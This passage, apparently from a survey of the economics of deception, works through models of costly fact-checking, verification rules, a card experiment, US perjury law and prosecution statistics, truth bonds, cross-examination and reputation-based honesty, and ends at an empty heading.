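Lying and checking can also coexist without a fine. In the model by Sadakane and Tam, the buyer hears a claim and then decides whether to pay for a check, without being bound to any rule. The check shows whether the claim is true, but not the car's quality score. Dealers want the highest price. The buyer's loss is the squared gap between the price and the true score, plus the cost of any check.

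Suppose scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and a check costs 0.01. In the equilibrium that is best for the buyer, dealers whose cars score above 0.25 state the exact score. Dealers whose cars score below 0.05 lie by claiming a score above 0.25. In the version that Sadakane and Tam work out in detail, dealers with the worst cars tell the biggest lies, so a dealer whose car scores 0 claims a 1. Dealers whose cars score between 0.05 and 0.25 truthfully state only that range. The buyer never checks this claim, because these cars differ too little to justify the cost, and pays 0.15.

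The buyer checks the precise claims at random. If dealers care only about the average price, the buyer checks about 71% of claims of 0.51 and 85% of claims of 1. A car claimed to be a 1 sells for 0.99 if the buyer doesn't check and for 0 if the buyer catches a lie, so falsely claiming a 1 brings 0.15 on average, the same as the vague claim. As in Dziuda and Salas's market, a dealer with a 0.2 car gains nothing by claiming a 1, because a buyer who caught the lie would assume the car was among the worst.

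### Where the buyer's gain comes from

The buyer's average loss in this example is 0.009, compared with 0.083 without a detector. Sadakane and Tam show that the whole net gain comes from deterrence. If a buyer checks only some high claims, the information from a check must be worth exactly what the check costs, so the buyer would do just as well by secretly not checking. The buyer gains because the possibility of a check deters dealers with middling cars from making high claims, which makes those claims informative even when nobody checks them.

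The buyer would be worse off if more dealers lied, even though checks would then reveal more. In the best equilibrium, liars don't outnumber honest dealers at any claim the buyer might check. In the example, liars make up 1% of dealers who claim a 1 and close to half of those who make the lowest precise claims.

The buyer also needs a reason to be suspicious. With a checking cost of *c*, an equilibrium with checks exists only if *c* is below 1/4 and the average score is below 1/2 + √(1/4 − *c*). At a cost of 0.16, the average must be below 0.8. If buyers already expect a higher average, lying can be profitable only when liars are so rare that a check isn't worth its cost.

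When most products are bad, a broad quality standard can give buyers more reason to check. In an example from Sadakane and Tam, 80% of products score 0, 10% score 0.8 and 10% score 1, and a check costs 0.2025. Distinguishing a 0.8 from a 0 is never worth that much, so buyers wouldn't check a claim of exactly 0.8. But they would check the broader claim "0.8 or 1" if half the sellers making it were lying. The 0.8 products can then stand out from the worthless ones, and the buyer's loss falls from 0.085 to 0.083.

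### Catching the lie or learning the score

With free detectors that worked half the time, the buyer did better with a state detector than with a lie detector. Sadakane and Tam find that lie detection is better for the buyer when the buyer chooses what to check and both kinds of check cost the same. The table applies their formulas to evenly spread scores.

| Cost of a check | Dealers below this score lie | Dealers above this score are precise | Buyer's loss, checking for lies | Buyer's loss, checking the score |
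|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.054 | 0.083 |

If a check reveals the car's score, a dealer can exaggerate safely, because the buyer still pays the right price after checking. Claims then carry no information, so the buyer has to check either every car or none. If a check reveals only whether the dealer lied, the buyer has to guess the score of a liar's car, and guesses low. The middle group therefore avoids high claims, and the buyer saves the cost of checking that group. This group shrinks as checks get cheaper, so the advantage of revealing only the lie falls from 27% of the loss when a check costs 0.04 to 13% when it costs 0.01.

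Sadakane and Tam apply this to fact-checking organisations, which can either judge politicians' statements or explain the underlying issues. They argue that judging statements may serve the public better, even though it conveys less information. But their comparison uses the best equilibrium for lie detection, and there is always another in which buyers ignore claims and never check. When buyers can check the score instead, they check every car in every equilibrium, provided that checking costs less than 0.083 in this example.

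### When the sender doesn't know what a check costs

A politician rarely knows which reporters will look into a statement, or how easily voters will find the results. Shaver (2025), in *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, therefore assumes that only the receiver knows the cost of checking. In any equilibrium where communication affects the receiver's decision, senders above some threshold tell the truth and those below it imitate them. Apart from one borderline case, liars copy every claim that honest senders make, and the receiver checks each of these claims with some probability.

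In Sadakane and Tam's equilibrium, some dealers make a vague claim that nobody checks, and a dealer who unexpectedly says "0.24" gets the lowest price. Shaver assumes that the receiver believes such a claim. Dealers with the best cars in the vague group would then name their scores, so the unchecked vague claim disappears.

Receivers can also gain from the information itself when their checking costs are private. Suppose a check is worth 0.16 and receivers' costs are evenly spread from 0 to 0.4. The 40% with costs below 0.16 will check. Their costs average 0.08, so their net gain averages 0.08.

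Deterrence can make checks more informative too. Suppose scores of 0, 0.45 and 1 are equally common, and checking costs range up to nearly 2.5. In one equilibrium, dealers with either of the lower scores claim a 1, and checking a claim would reduce the buyer's squared error by 0.133 on average. In another, dealers with a score of 0.45 tell the truth because they might be checked, and the average reduction is close to 0.167. The reduction is larger because a flagged claim of 1 now means the score is 0, while in the first equilibrium the score could also be 0.45.

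As checking becomes nearly free, receivers check almost every claim, yet senders of the lowest type keep lying. If they stopped, receivers would have no reason to check even at a tiny cost, and these senders would again benefit from lying. They also lose nothing by lying, because a caught lie reveals only what an honest statement would have revealed. In the example with three scores, a third of all statements would be lies, but the buyer would be almost fully informed.

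### A fact-checker with a policy

A fact-checking organisation can avoid the circularity by committing to check claims even when it expects them to be true. *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking* (Levkun, 2022) studies a fact-checker that announces how often it will check each claim. Each check has a cost and may fail to reach a verdict. The sender can also stay silent.

In the usual example, 100 of the 300 cars are good, and here half of all checks fail. If the fact-checker checks every claim, all the dealers with good cars and at least 100 of those with bad cars say "good". Buyers accept only confirmed cars, because if they also accepted unconfirmed ones, all 200 dealers with bad cars would say "good" and most unconfirmed cars would be bad. The fact-checker therefore has to check at least 200 claims to confirm 50 good cars. If it cares only about buyers, who gain 1 from each good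 car, checking every claim is worthwhile at a cost of up to 0.25 per check.

Levkun proves that the best policy is to check everything when the cost of checking is below a threshold and nothing when it is above. Checking half the claims would halve both the cost and the benefit.

As long as checks sometimes fail, some dealers with bad cars keep lying. If every dealer with a bad car stayed silent, buyers would trust unconfirmed claims, and a dealer who lied would gain whenever the check failed. If checks never fail, there is an equilibrium in which only the 100 dealers with good cars make a claim. Checking is then worthwhile at any cost up to 1, compared with 0.5 if checks fail very rarely.

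A partisan fact-checker can serve buyers better than one who shares their interests. Since buyers buy only confirmed cars, a fact-checker who wants dealers to sell more also has a reason to check. If this fact-checker values each sale at 2, they will check at costs of up to 0.5, twice the limit for a fact-checker who cares only about buyers. If buyers would buy without information, a fact-checker who favors dealers would never check, and one who opposes them might be the most useful. Levkun acknowledges that these comparisons depend on how strongly each fact-checker cares about the outcome.

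Adding a second fact-checker can raise or lower the share of claims that get a verdict. Suppose there are two, both care only about buyers, and half of all checks fail. If a check costs less than 0.125, both check everything, and 75% of claims get a verdict, compared with 50% when one fact-checker works alone. If a check costs 0.2, either would check everything alone, but each would rather leave the work to the other. In one equilibrium, both check only some claims, and just 36% get a verdict. In two others, one of them does all the checking.

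A committed sender can also choose a less informative public message when checking becomes easier. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, Lukyanov and Safaryan find this result for a large audience whose members differ in how hard it is for them to check. The dealership chain similarly withdrew its honest admissions when detection improved.

### One check for two claims

Sometimes the receiver has time for only one check. In Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), for example, a job applicant describes two previous jobs to an employer who can call only one of the former bosses. Suppose performance in each job is rated from 1 to 5, all 25 combinations are equally likely, and the employer wants to hire only if the ratings add up to at least 7.

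An employer who ignores what applicants say can call the first boss every time and hire anyone rated 4 or 5. This rule is wrong for six of the 25 combinations. Asking for both ratings and checking one at random is worse, averaging seven mistakes. Applicants with 14 of the 15 unsuitable combinations can claim a total of 7 by inflating a single rating, and the check misses that lie half the time.

The best rule is to ask the applicant to name a job rated 5 and to hire if the boss confirms the rating. The employer then makes five mistakes by hiring applicants rated (5,1) and (1,5) and turning away those rated (3,4), (4,3) and (4,4).

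Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better. Consider a suitable applicant rated (3,4) and two unsuitable ones rated (3,3) and (2,4). If the employer would hire the (3,4) applicant after checking the first job, the (3,3) applicant can get hired by saying the same things. If the employer checks the second job instead, the (2,4) applicant can get hired the same way. So any rule makes at least one mistake among the three. The 25 combinations contain five such trios that don't overlap, so any rule makes at least five mistakes.

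Random checks can help even when one fact reveals nothing by itself. If a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, a judge who can question only one of them should ask the lawyer what each witness said, then toss a coin to choose which one to question. For any problem with two facts, the best rule needs no randomness beyond a fair coin toss, and it never leads to the wrong decision more than a third of the time. The receiver doesn't need to commit to the rule, because the sender has a best response that makes following the rule the receiver's best choice.

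### The card experiment

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested this model with 192 participants in Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and told a receiver what they were. The receiver saw one of the cards and then accepted or rejected the hand, which was good if the cards added up to at least 11. Senders earned 50 pence for every acceptance, and receivers earned 50 pence each time they accepted a good hand or rejected a bad one. In half the sessions the receiver chose which card to see, and in the other half the sender chose. In theory the receiver can do equally well in both versions by accepting hands with at least one card of 7 or more.

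| | Receiver chose the card | Sender chose the card |
|---|---|---|
| Bad hands that senders reported truthfully | 19% | 20% |
| Receiver saw the card with the higher claim (left) or higher value (right), if the sender claimed a good hand | 65% | 96% |
| Decisions that matched the theory | 75% | 83% |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 77% |

Burdea and her co-authors expected receivers to do better when senders chose the card, because showing the best card is an obvious strategy. When the receiver chooses, the predicted outcome requires some senders to lie in a particular pattern even though they gain nothing by it. Decisions matched the theory more often when senders chose, but the difference in correct decisions was small and could easily have been due to chance. When receivers chose the card, they uncovered a false claim in 30% of the cases where the sender claimed a good hand, and they nearly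 always rejected the hand when this happened.

In a revised version of the paper, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) calculated how well other strategies would have done against the same senders. A receiver who chose which card to check should have checked the higher claim and accepted only if the sender claimed a good hand and the card matched the claim and was at least 7. This rule would have given the right decision 84.8% of the time, against a best possible 85.3%. It would have beaten the 81.3% that theory predicts because some senders admitted to bad hands or lied about their higher card. The actual receivers missed part of this gain because they checked the lower claim about a third of the time and accepted too often when the card matched the claim but was low.

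## Perjury penalties and cross-examination

In a courtroom, witnesses swear to tell the truth, the opposing side questions them, and a prosecutor can later charge those who lied. A lying witness is punished only if something contradicts the testimony, a prosecutor then brings a charge, and the prosecution proves that the witness knew the statement was false. Suppose something contradicts half of all lies, prosecutors charge one in a hundred of those, and nine in ten charges end in a conviction. The chance of punishment is then 0.45%. If cross-examination exposed every lie, the chance would still be only 0.9%. (The worked figures in this section are the reference's own calculations.)

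### What US law punishes

The U.S. Code's chapter *Perjury* (2024) contains two main offences. Section 1621 covers anyone under oath who willfully states something material that they don't believe to be true. Section 1623, which Congress added in 1970, applies only to court and grand jury proceedings and is easier to prove. As the Congressional Research Service (2014) explains, the witness need only have lied "knowingly", which is less demanding than "willfully". If a witness has made two sworn statements that can't both be true, prosecutors don't have to show which one was false, although the witness can defend themselves by showing that they believed each statement when they made it. Section 1623 also drops the traditional two-witness rule, under which one person's word is not enough to convict. The usual maximum sentence for either offence is five years.

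Perjury requires a willful intent to give false testimony, so false statements that result from confusion or faulty memory are not perjury. This standard definition comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Dunnigan*, which the Congressional Research Service's *Perjury Under Federal Law* (2010) quotes.

Witnesses can sometimes escape a section 1623 charge by admitting the lie during the same proceeding. The statute requires that the lie has not yet substantially affected the proceeding, "or" that its exposure has not become obviously inevitable. The Department of Justice's *Comparison Of Perjury Statutes* lists "either three or four requirements" for this defence, because courts have disagreed about whether a witness must meet both conditions or only one. The stricter reading deters lying better, because witnesses who could always retract a lie when they were about to be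 caught would risk no perjury penalty by telling it. Under section 1621, retracting is not a complete defence and only helps a witness argue that the false statement wasn't intentional.

### Could penalties alone keep witnesses honest?

Federal prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury. In the year to September 2025, they charged ten of 79,029 defendants with it, according to U.S. Courts' *Criminal Defendants Commenced (Excluding Transfers), by Offense*. An older series, U.S. Courts' *Criminal Defendants Filed, by Offense*, shows 110 perjury defendants in 1995 and 34 in 2010, but the comparison is rough because the classification changed in 2005. Both tables list defendants by their main offence, so they leave out perjury charged alongside something more serious. TRAC's *False declarations before grand jury or court*, from a data centre at Syracuse University, listed two section 1623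 prosecutions in the 2026 fiscal year as of March.

Prosecutors usually win the perjury cases they bring. U.S. Courts' *Criminal Defendants Disposed of, by Type of Disposition and Offense* lists 14 perjury defendants whose cases ended in the year to September 2025. Thirteen pleaded guilty, a judge or prosecutor dropped the other case, and none went to trial. Nine of the 13 received prison sentences, with a median of six months, according to U.S. Courts' *Criminal Defendants Sentenced After Conviction, by Offense*. Prosecutors probably choose cases they are sure to win, so most liars escape punishment because they are never charged.

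The deterrence condition from the first section, *q* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *P*), shows roughly how far these numbers are from keeping witnesses honest. If a witness could avoid a year in prison by lying, and every convicted perjurer got the maximum of five years, the chance of punishment would have to be at least one in six. Thirteen convictions a year would be enough only if witnesses told no more than 78 material lies a year in all federal proceedings. Federal courts tried 1,555 criminal defendants that year, so this would allow one lie for every 20 defendants tried, and none in civil cases. With the actual median sentence of six months, the limit would be 19 lies. Even these limits are too high, because they assume that a convicted perjurer also loses what the lie gained, whereas a defendant who is acquitted by lying can't be tried again for the same crime.

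Nobody knows how many witnesses lie. Cooter and Emons (2000), in *Truth-Bonding and Other Truth-Revealing Mechanisms for Courts*, cite a 1950s study of 312 disputed paternity cases in Chicago, in which researchers concluded that 93% of the people tested had lied in some way about their sexual relationship. That figure isn't much use for courts in general, because the researchers relied on a lie detector, counted small exaggerations as lies, and looked only at disputed cases.

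The official counts also miss some punishment. Judges can increase a convicted defendant's sentence for lying at trial, even if the lie was never charged as a separate crime. The Supreme Court upheld such an increase in *Dunnigan*. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Individuals Sentenced Under Each Chapter Two Guideline* and its accompanying tables show that judges applied the main perjury guideline in 18 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, but increased 1,355 sentences because the defendant had obstructed justice. The larger number also includes defendants who obstructed justice in other ways, such as destroying evidence or threatening witnesses.

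This increase is a weak deterrent for a guilty defendant. For a typical first offender whose recommended range starts at 33 months, it raises the bottom of the range to 41 months. If the truth would certainly lead to conviction and an undetected lie to acquittal, then lying avoids a 33-month sentence when it works and adds eight months when it fails. The jury would have to detect at least 80% of such lies for telling the truth to result in a shorter sentence on average.

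Cooter and Emons found that prosecutors tend to bring perjury charges when they can't convict someone of the underlying crime, as with Alger Hiss, whom the government accused of spying for the Soviet Union. Prosecutors also charge police officers who lie repeatedly, and witnesses in civil suits when there is clear proof that they lied for gain. An ordinary witness whose testimony conflicts with someone else's is unlikely to be charged.

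### Truth bonds

Much of the difficulty in punishing perjury comes from having to prove intent. Cooter and Emons propose that witnesses instead post a bond, which they would forfeit if facts later contradicted their testimony, whether or not they had lied. The bond's size would depend on how much the witness stood to gain from the testimony and how likely the facts were to come out.

In Cooter and Emons's model, a witness sees something "better" or "worse" for their own interests, and reports both what they saw and whether they are certain of it. In one of their examples, the witness saw something "worse" but is uncertain. The court will later receive evidence that points to "worse" two-thirds of the time and to "better" one-third of the time.

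| Testimony | Gain to the witness | Chance of contradiction | Sanction if contradicted | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better", certain | 17 | 2/3 | 33 | −5 |
| "Worse", certain | 11 | 1/3 | 18 | 5 |
| "Better", uncertain | 7 | 2/3 | 3 | 5 |
| "Worse", uncertain (the truth) | 5 | 1/3 | 0 | 5 |

No lie earns more than the truth, and slightly larger sanctions would make every lie earn less. The scheme also punishes false certainty, which perjury law rarely does. Giving the least profitable testimony costs nothing, so a neutral bystander who makes a mistake loses nothing. A witness who honestly reports "better" can lose the bond by bad luck. In the example, a witness who saw "better" but was uncertain would lose a bond of 3 one time in three and end up with 6 on average, still more than they could get by saying "worse" with the same uncertainty.

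A lie that gains a witness 2 requires a bond of 3 when the chance of contradiction is two-thirds, but 200 when it is 1%, and few witnesses could post a bond a hundred times larger than their gain. Cooter and Emons also leave a bargaining problem unsolved. The opposing side would ask for the bond and pay the court a fair price for it, but after the testimony both sides could do better by agreeing to exclude the court. Some witnesses who could no longer profit from slanting their testimony would also refuse to testify unless the law compelled them.

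Bonds don't help when nothing can contradict the testimony. For example, an economist who puts a company's market share below 20% can always quibble about the definition of the market. Cooter and Emons suggest asking whether at least half of industrial economists at major universities would agree, given the same evidence. This test requires someone to ask that question and get a clear answer.

### The literal truth

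In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the questioner is responsible for getting a clear answer. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was testifying at his company's bankruptcy hearing. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any. Bronston replied that the company once had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he had also kept a personal account in Geneva for several years. The Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction because his answer, though misleading, was literally true.

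In Sobel's terms, Bronston deceived without lying. The vague labels in the previous section on small lies worked similarly, but a car buyer in that model could only accept or refuse the car, while a lawyer can ask a follow-up question. If the lawyer had asked "Did you personally ever have a Swiss account?", Bronston would have had to tell the truth, tell a lie that bank records could expose, or visibly avoid the question again.

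The Court preferred to leave misleading answers to further questioning, which can clarify them while the witness is still there. Punishing these answers directly would spare the lawyer this work, but a witness can't control what listeners infer, and many honest witnesses answer a slightly different question from the one they were asked.

Follow-up questions work less well against a witness who says "I don't remember". A prosecutor would have to prove what the witness remembered, and Cooter and Emons point out that a witness with a stake in the case can also lower the risk of prosecution by claiming to be unsure. The main drawback of feigning ignorance, as in the experiment with financial advisers, is that it persuades fewer people than a confident lie.

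### What more questions can expose

Cross-examination makes a witness say more, and a liar has to keep each new answer consistent with the earlier ones and with facts that other people know. The questioner can ask about details the witness hasn't prepared for, such as the weather or where everyone was sitting. The questioner also has a reason to search for mistakes that a neutral judge might not look for. DeBenedetto and Peruzzi (2026) describe the aim as undermining the reliability of testimony rather than offering direct evidence that it is false.

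More questions also give an honest witness more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each question independently has a 10% chance of tripping up a liar and a 2% chance of tripping up an honest witness with an imperfect memory.

| Questions | Liars who contradict themselves | Honest witnesses who do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 50 | 99% | 64% |

The gap between the rate of catching liars and the rate of false alarms is widest at about 20 questions. After that, if the judge treats any contradiction as a sign of lying, more questions weaken deterrence because they raise the false-alarm rate more than the detection rate. A judge who counted contradictions instead could keep learning from further questions.

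*Communication with Forgetful Liars* (Jehiel, 2021) explains how inconsistency can expose liars even if nobody checks the facts. The receiver asks about the same thing more than once. Honest senders can repeat the truth, but liars remember that they lied and forget what they said, so they have to guess. Jehiel assumes that their guesses reflect the lies senders tell in equilibrium across all states. He finds conditions under which the receiver almost always learns the truth, and others under which senders tell several different lies.

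Suppose, for example, that a car's quality score can be any of 101 equally common values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A buyer asks the dealer for the score twice, with enough time between the questions for a liar to forget what he said, and pays nothing if the answers differ. In one equilibrium, the only lie is "1", so liars can work out what they said and repeat it safely. A dealer with a 0.90 car who said "0.95" would later assume that he had said "1", and would contradict himself. The buyer can therefore believe a repeated "0.95".

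All the liars claim "1", which lowers the price for that claim to about 0.13. At that price, only dealers with the 13 worst scores find it worthwhile to lie. If scores came in steps of 0.001, only about 4% of dealers would lie. With neither the second question nor a detector, the buyer would learn nothing from the dealers' claims.

Asking the same question twice doesn't stop people who tell the standard lie, because a suspect who says "I was at home asleep" doesn't need a good memory to repeat it. A questioner has to move on to details that have no standard answer, and even then a liar who has rehearsed or taken notes may cope. The model also assumes that honest people remember the truth perfectly, which real witnesses don't.

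### When cross-examination hurts honest people

The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but he also warned that a lawyer could use it to make the truth look false. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) quotes both remarks and shows how much this danger depends on who chooses the questions.

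In one model, a plaintiff and a defendant look for evidence, at a cost. They can't tell outright lies but can withhold what they find. Sometimes there is one piece of evidence, which usually points to the correct verdict, and sometimes there is a second piece that settles the case. If the plaintiff presents only a favourable first piece and the defendant has no answer, the judge can't tell whether the plaintiff is hiding the second. The defendant's lawyer then questions the plaintiff. The lawyer can choose how easy the questions are to fail, which works like setting a detector's threshold. Failing carries no penalty except the risk of losing the case.

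Fluet and Lanzi give a numerical example in which 85% of plaintiffs who hide evidence and 44% of honest plaintiffs fail. Out of 1,000 plaintiffs who have found evidence, about 302 present a single favourable piece and face a defendant who has no answer. Of these, 250 have hidden nothing and 52 have hidden evidence. Some of the honest plaintiffs are also in the wrong, because their one piece of evidence is misleading. Altogether, 175 of the 302 deserve to win.

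Without cross-examination, all 302 plaintiffs win, and 127 of those rulings are wrong. With it, 154 plaintiffs fail it, including 110 who have hidden nothing. Half of the 154 deserved to win, so ruling against them causes as many errors as it prevents, and the total stays at 127. This happens because the lawyer makes the questions as hard as possible while keeping the judge willing to rule against anyone who fails. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor leaves the judge at 50% for the same reason.

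In this model, the threat of cross-examination doesn't make plaintiffs more open, because a plaintiff who revealed the damaging evidence would certainly lose. But it does discourage both sides from looking for evidence, so courts make more mistakes overall. In the example, the plaintiff's chance of finding evidence falls from 86% to 79%, and the defendant's from 50% to 31%, since cross-examination can partly replace having an answer.

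Fluet and Lanzi's remedy is redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer asks further questions. This helps some concealers as well as honest plaintiffs, but the benefit of helping honest plaintiffs is greater. Given the evidence the parties have found, the two rounds of questioning together produce the fewest possible errors. If the amount of evidence in the example stayed the same, only 6% of honest plaintiffs and 57% of concealers would fail both rounds, and the number of wrong rulings would fall from 127 to 103. Plaintiffs would still have less reason to look for evidence than if there were no questioning, so courts do better overall only if the benefit of questioning outweighs the loss of evidence.

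The result requires that the lawyer can finely adjust the questions and that the judge knows how often honest people fail them. Fluet and Lanzi reach the same conclusions if the lawyer refuses to cross-examine a plaintiff who is known to have hidden nothing, so the result doesn't depend on the lawyer being dishonest. US colleges have debated a similar choice for sexual assault hearings. Opponents of cross-examination said it would deter people from reporting assaults, and supporters said the accused had a right to it. One proposal was to have a neutral examiner select from the accused's proposed questions.

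Costs can also keep people from testifying at all. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet study parties who can misrepresent evidence at a cost. In equilibrium, at most one side testifies. A side testifies when the evidence strongly favours it, and neither testifies when the evidence is close to what the judge already expected.

### Demeanour and questioning in experiments

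Courts often defend live testimony because it lets judges and jurors watch the witness. But judgments based on demeanour were only about 54% accurate in the figure given earlier. If errors are equally common for liars and honest people, a judge with that accuracy disbelieves 54% of liars and 46% of honest witnesses. Under the condition that allows for false alarms, the loss from being disbelieved would then have to be almost six times the gain from a successful lie to deter lying. At the 70% accuracy reported for judgments based on checkable details, the loss would have to be only three-quarters of the gain.

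There is much less evidence on cross-examination itself. Zajac and Hayne (2003) questioned five- and six-year-olds about an event the children had taken part in, and later challenged their answers in the style of a cross-examination. Most changed some answers, including correct ones. The children weren't trying to deceive anyone, so the experiment measures the harm to honest witnesses, not how many liars such questioning would catch. Adults may also be less likely to change their answers.

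Questioning can expose lies well when the questioner holds evidence the witness doesn't know about. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006) had 82 police trainees each interview a mock suspect who was either lying or telling the truth. Half the trainees had learned to hold back their evidence and first ask questions that would get a liar to contradict it. These trainees judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the others. This is harder in a trial, because both sides usually have to show each other much of their evidence beforehand, and a witness who has seen it can prepare a story to fit.

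## Reputation when only some lies come to light

Most witnesses testify once, but a car dealer needs buyers to believe next month's claims too. If a dealer caught lying loses credibility, the lost business works like a fine, so even a detector that misses most lies may keep the dealer honest. The worked figures in this section are the reference's own calculations.

Suppose a dealer sells one car a month and gains *v* in each month that buyers believe what the dealer says. A lie brings an extra *g*. The dealer keeps this gain even if the lie comes to light, because the buyer has already paid. Lies come to light with probability *q*, and buyers never believe an exposed liar again. Write δ for the weight that the dealer puts on next month compared with this month. It is below 1 if the dealer is impatient or might go out of business. The trust that an exposed liar loses is worth

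δ*v* + δ²*v* + δ³*v* + … = δ*v*/(1 − δ),

so honesty pays when

*g* ≤ *q*δ*v*/(1 − δ).

With *v* = 1, *g* = 2 and δ = 0.9, future trust is worth 9, and *q* must be at least 22% to keep the dealer honest. With δ = 0.99, a detection rate of about 2% is enough. With δ = 0.6, future trust is worth only 1.5, so the dealer would lie even if every lie were detected.

The condition assumes that later buyers hear about exposed lies. In the card game with project managers described earlier, exposure clearly harmed managers only when they kept the same investor.

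### What a clean record shows

Suppose half of all senders always lie, the other half never do, and *q* is 20% with no false alarms. A liar gets through ten statements without exposure 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 11%. By Bayes' rule, ten clean statements raise the chance that a sender is honest from 50% to

1/(1 + 0.8¹⁰) = 90%.

Five clean statements raise it to 75%, and twenty to 99%.

Buyers often see a score instead of a seller's full record. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study a score that rises when a seller admits that a product is bad, falls when a lie is detected, and stays the same when a lie goes undetected. If a dealer lies about five of every ten bad cars and one of those lies is detected, the score reflects five honest admissions and one lie. It therefore settles around 83%, although the dealer is honest about only 50% of bad cars.

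A buyer who knows the detection rate can correct a seller's score for undetected lies. Arcaklioglu and Eksin find that, when the score adjusts slowly, sellers profit from managing it only because buyers take it at face value. If buyers correct the score, a seller does best by always telling the truth or always lying.

### False alarms and forgiveness

Now suppose the detector also flags 5% of true statements. An honest dealer has a 60% chance of getting through ten months without a flag, but only an 8% chance of getting through fifty. If one flag ends trust for good, honesty pays when

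*g* ≤ (*q* − *r*)δ*v*/(1 − δ(1 − *r*)).

In the example with δ = 0.9, the required detection rate rises from 22% to 37%, partly because a good reputation is less worth protecting when the dealer will probably lose it to a false alarm anyway. The total value of being an honest dealer falls from 10 to 6.9.

Forgiveness recovers some of this value. If the detector catches half of all lies, buyers can ignore a flagged dealer for ten months and then start believing the dealer again. Ten months is just long enough to make honesty worthwhile, and forgiving the dealer after that raises the value of being honest to 7.7. If the detector catches 90% of lies, four months is enough.

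Permanent distrust may also be an empty threat, because a sender and receiver who have stopped communicating could both gain by starting again. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) shows that when the two can renegotiate, the receiver never reaches the best outcome that repetition could otherwise support. By contrast, cooperation can survive renegotiation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Building trust in order to spend it

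The 90% figure above depends on the assumption that liars lie every time. In Sobel (1985), *A Theory of Credibility*, the receiver doesn't know the sender's motives, and a sender becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate information. An enemy can therefore behave like a friend for a while and then use that credibility to deceive the receiver.

Suppose an opportunist makes ten statements on which a lie gains 1, followed by one on which it gains 10. Once a lie is detected, the receiver never trusts the sender again. At a detection rate of 20%, an early lie gains 1 but loses at least 0.2 × 10 = 2 in expected later gains, so the opportunist tells the truth ten times and then lies. An honest sender would have the same record, so ten statements without a detected lie leave the chance of honesty at 50%. A receiver who needs 50% confidence will still believe the eleventh statement.

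With the worse detector, which catches 5% of lies, opportunists lie from the start, and 40% of them are exposed before the big lie. The better detector exposes none of them by then, but it still protects the receiver. If each lie harms the receiver as much as it benefits the sender, an opportunist does 10 units of damage on average with the better detector and 14 with the worse one.

*Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) studies a health agency that always wants the public to take precautions, while the public wants to do so only when the risk is high. The public later learns the true risk, so every false warning comes to light. But the public thinks the agency might be a type that exaggerates at a fixed, tolerable rate. In the agency's best equilibrium, it mixes true and false reports while its reputation is moderate. Once its reputation is very high,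 it warns of danger every time, and the public still obeys. The agency eventually loses its reputation, but if it is patient enough, this happens too late to matter much to it.

### Honest mistakes as cover

Senders who are sometimes wrong can more easily keep their credibility after a false statement is exposed. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to people with imperfect inside information about an asset. As Mathevet and colleagues describe it, a financial journalist is either always honest or willing to mislead investors and trade against them. A wrong prediction may be a lie or an honest mistake.

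Suppose an honest journalist's predictions are right 80% of the time, and an opportunist reverses one prediction in four. The opportunist is then right 65% of the time. If investors initially think the two types are equally likely, a record of seven right and three wrong lowers the probability that the journalist is honest only to 44%, and a record of eight right and two wrong raises it only to 63%. Events contradict 80% of the lies, but also 20% of the honest predictions.

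According to *How online misinformation works* (2025), lies and honest mistakes damage a person's reputation to different degrees. Investors can't make this distinction when they can't tell which one they have seen. Benabou and Laroque conclude that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out, and that limits on insider trading may be needed. Such limits can work even if detection doesn't improve, because they reduce the gain from lying.

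### When an honest adviser lies

Reputation can also make a well-meaning sender lie. In Morris (2001), *Political Correctness*, a policy maker consults an adviser who may share the policy maker's goals or may always want more of a certain policy. The adviser has imperfect information about whether the policy is needed. The policy maker later learns the truth and consults the same adviser on a second decision.

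Biased advisers recommend the policy more often than good ones, so recommending it damages an adviser's reputation even if the advice turns out to be right. Suppose good and biased advisers are equally common, their information is right 75% of the time, and biased advisers always recommend the policy. The chance that an adviser is good changes as follows, by Morris's formulas.

| Advice | Policy turns out to be needed | Policy turns out not to be needed |
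|---|---|---|
| Recommends the policy | falls from 50% to 43% | falls from 50% to 20% |
| Advises against it | rises to 100% | rises to 100% |

A good adviser whose information favours the policy may therefore advise against it to have more influence later. In this example, lying becomes worthwhile when the second decision matters to the adviser about twelve times as much as the first. If the second decision matters enough, the first piece of advice conveys no information in any equilibrium. When good advisers falsely advise against the policy, that advice becomes less informative, so lying does less harm and becomes more tempting.

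Keeping a record still has benefits for the policy maker. Biased advisers may give less biased advice to protect their reputations, and the policy maker learns something about whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice.

The problem depends on the receiver knowing which way a biased adviser leans. In the models by Sobel and by Benabou and Laroque, a bad adviser wants the receiver to be wrong in either direction, so no particular recommendation looks suspicious and honest advice does not hurt the adviser's reputation. The problem also requires the adviser's information to be imperfect. If it were perfect, any wrong statement would be a lie, and advisers who cared enough about the future could all tell the truth in equilibrium.

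### Senders with hidden scruples

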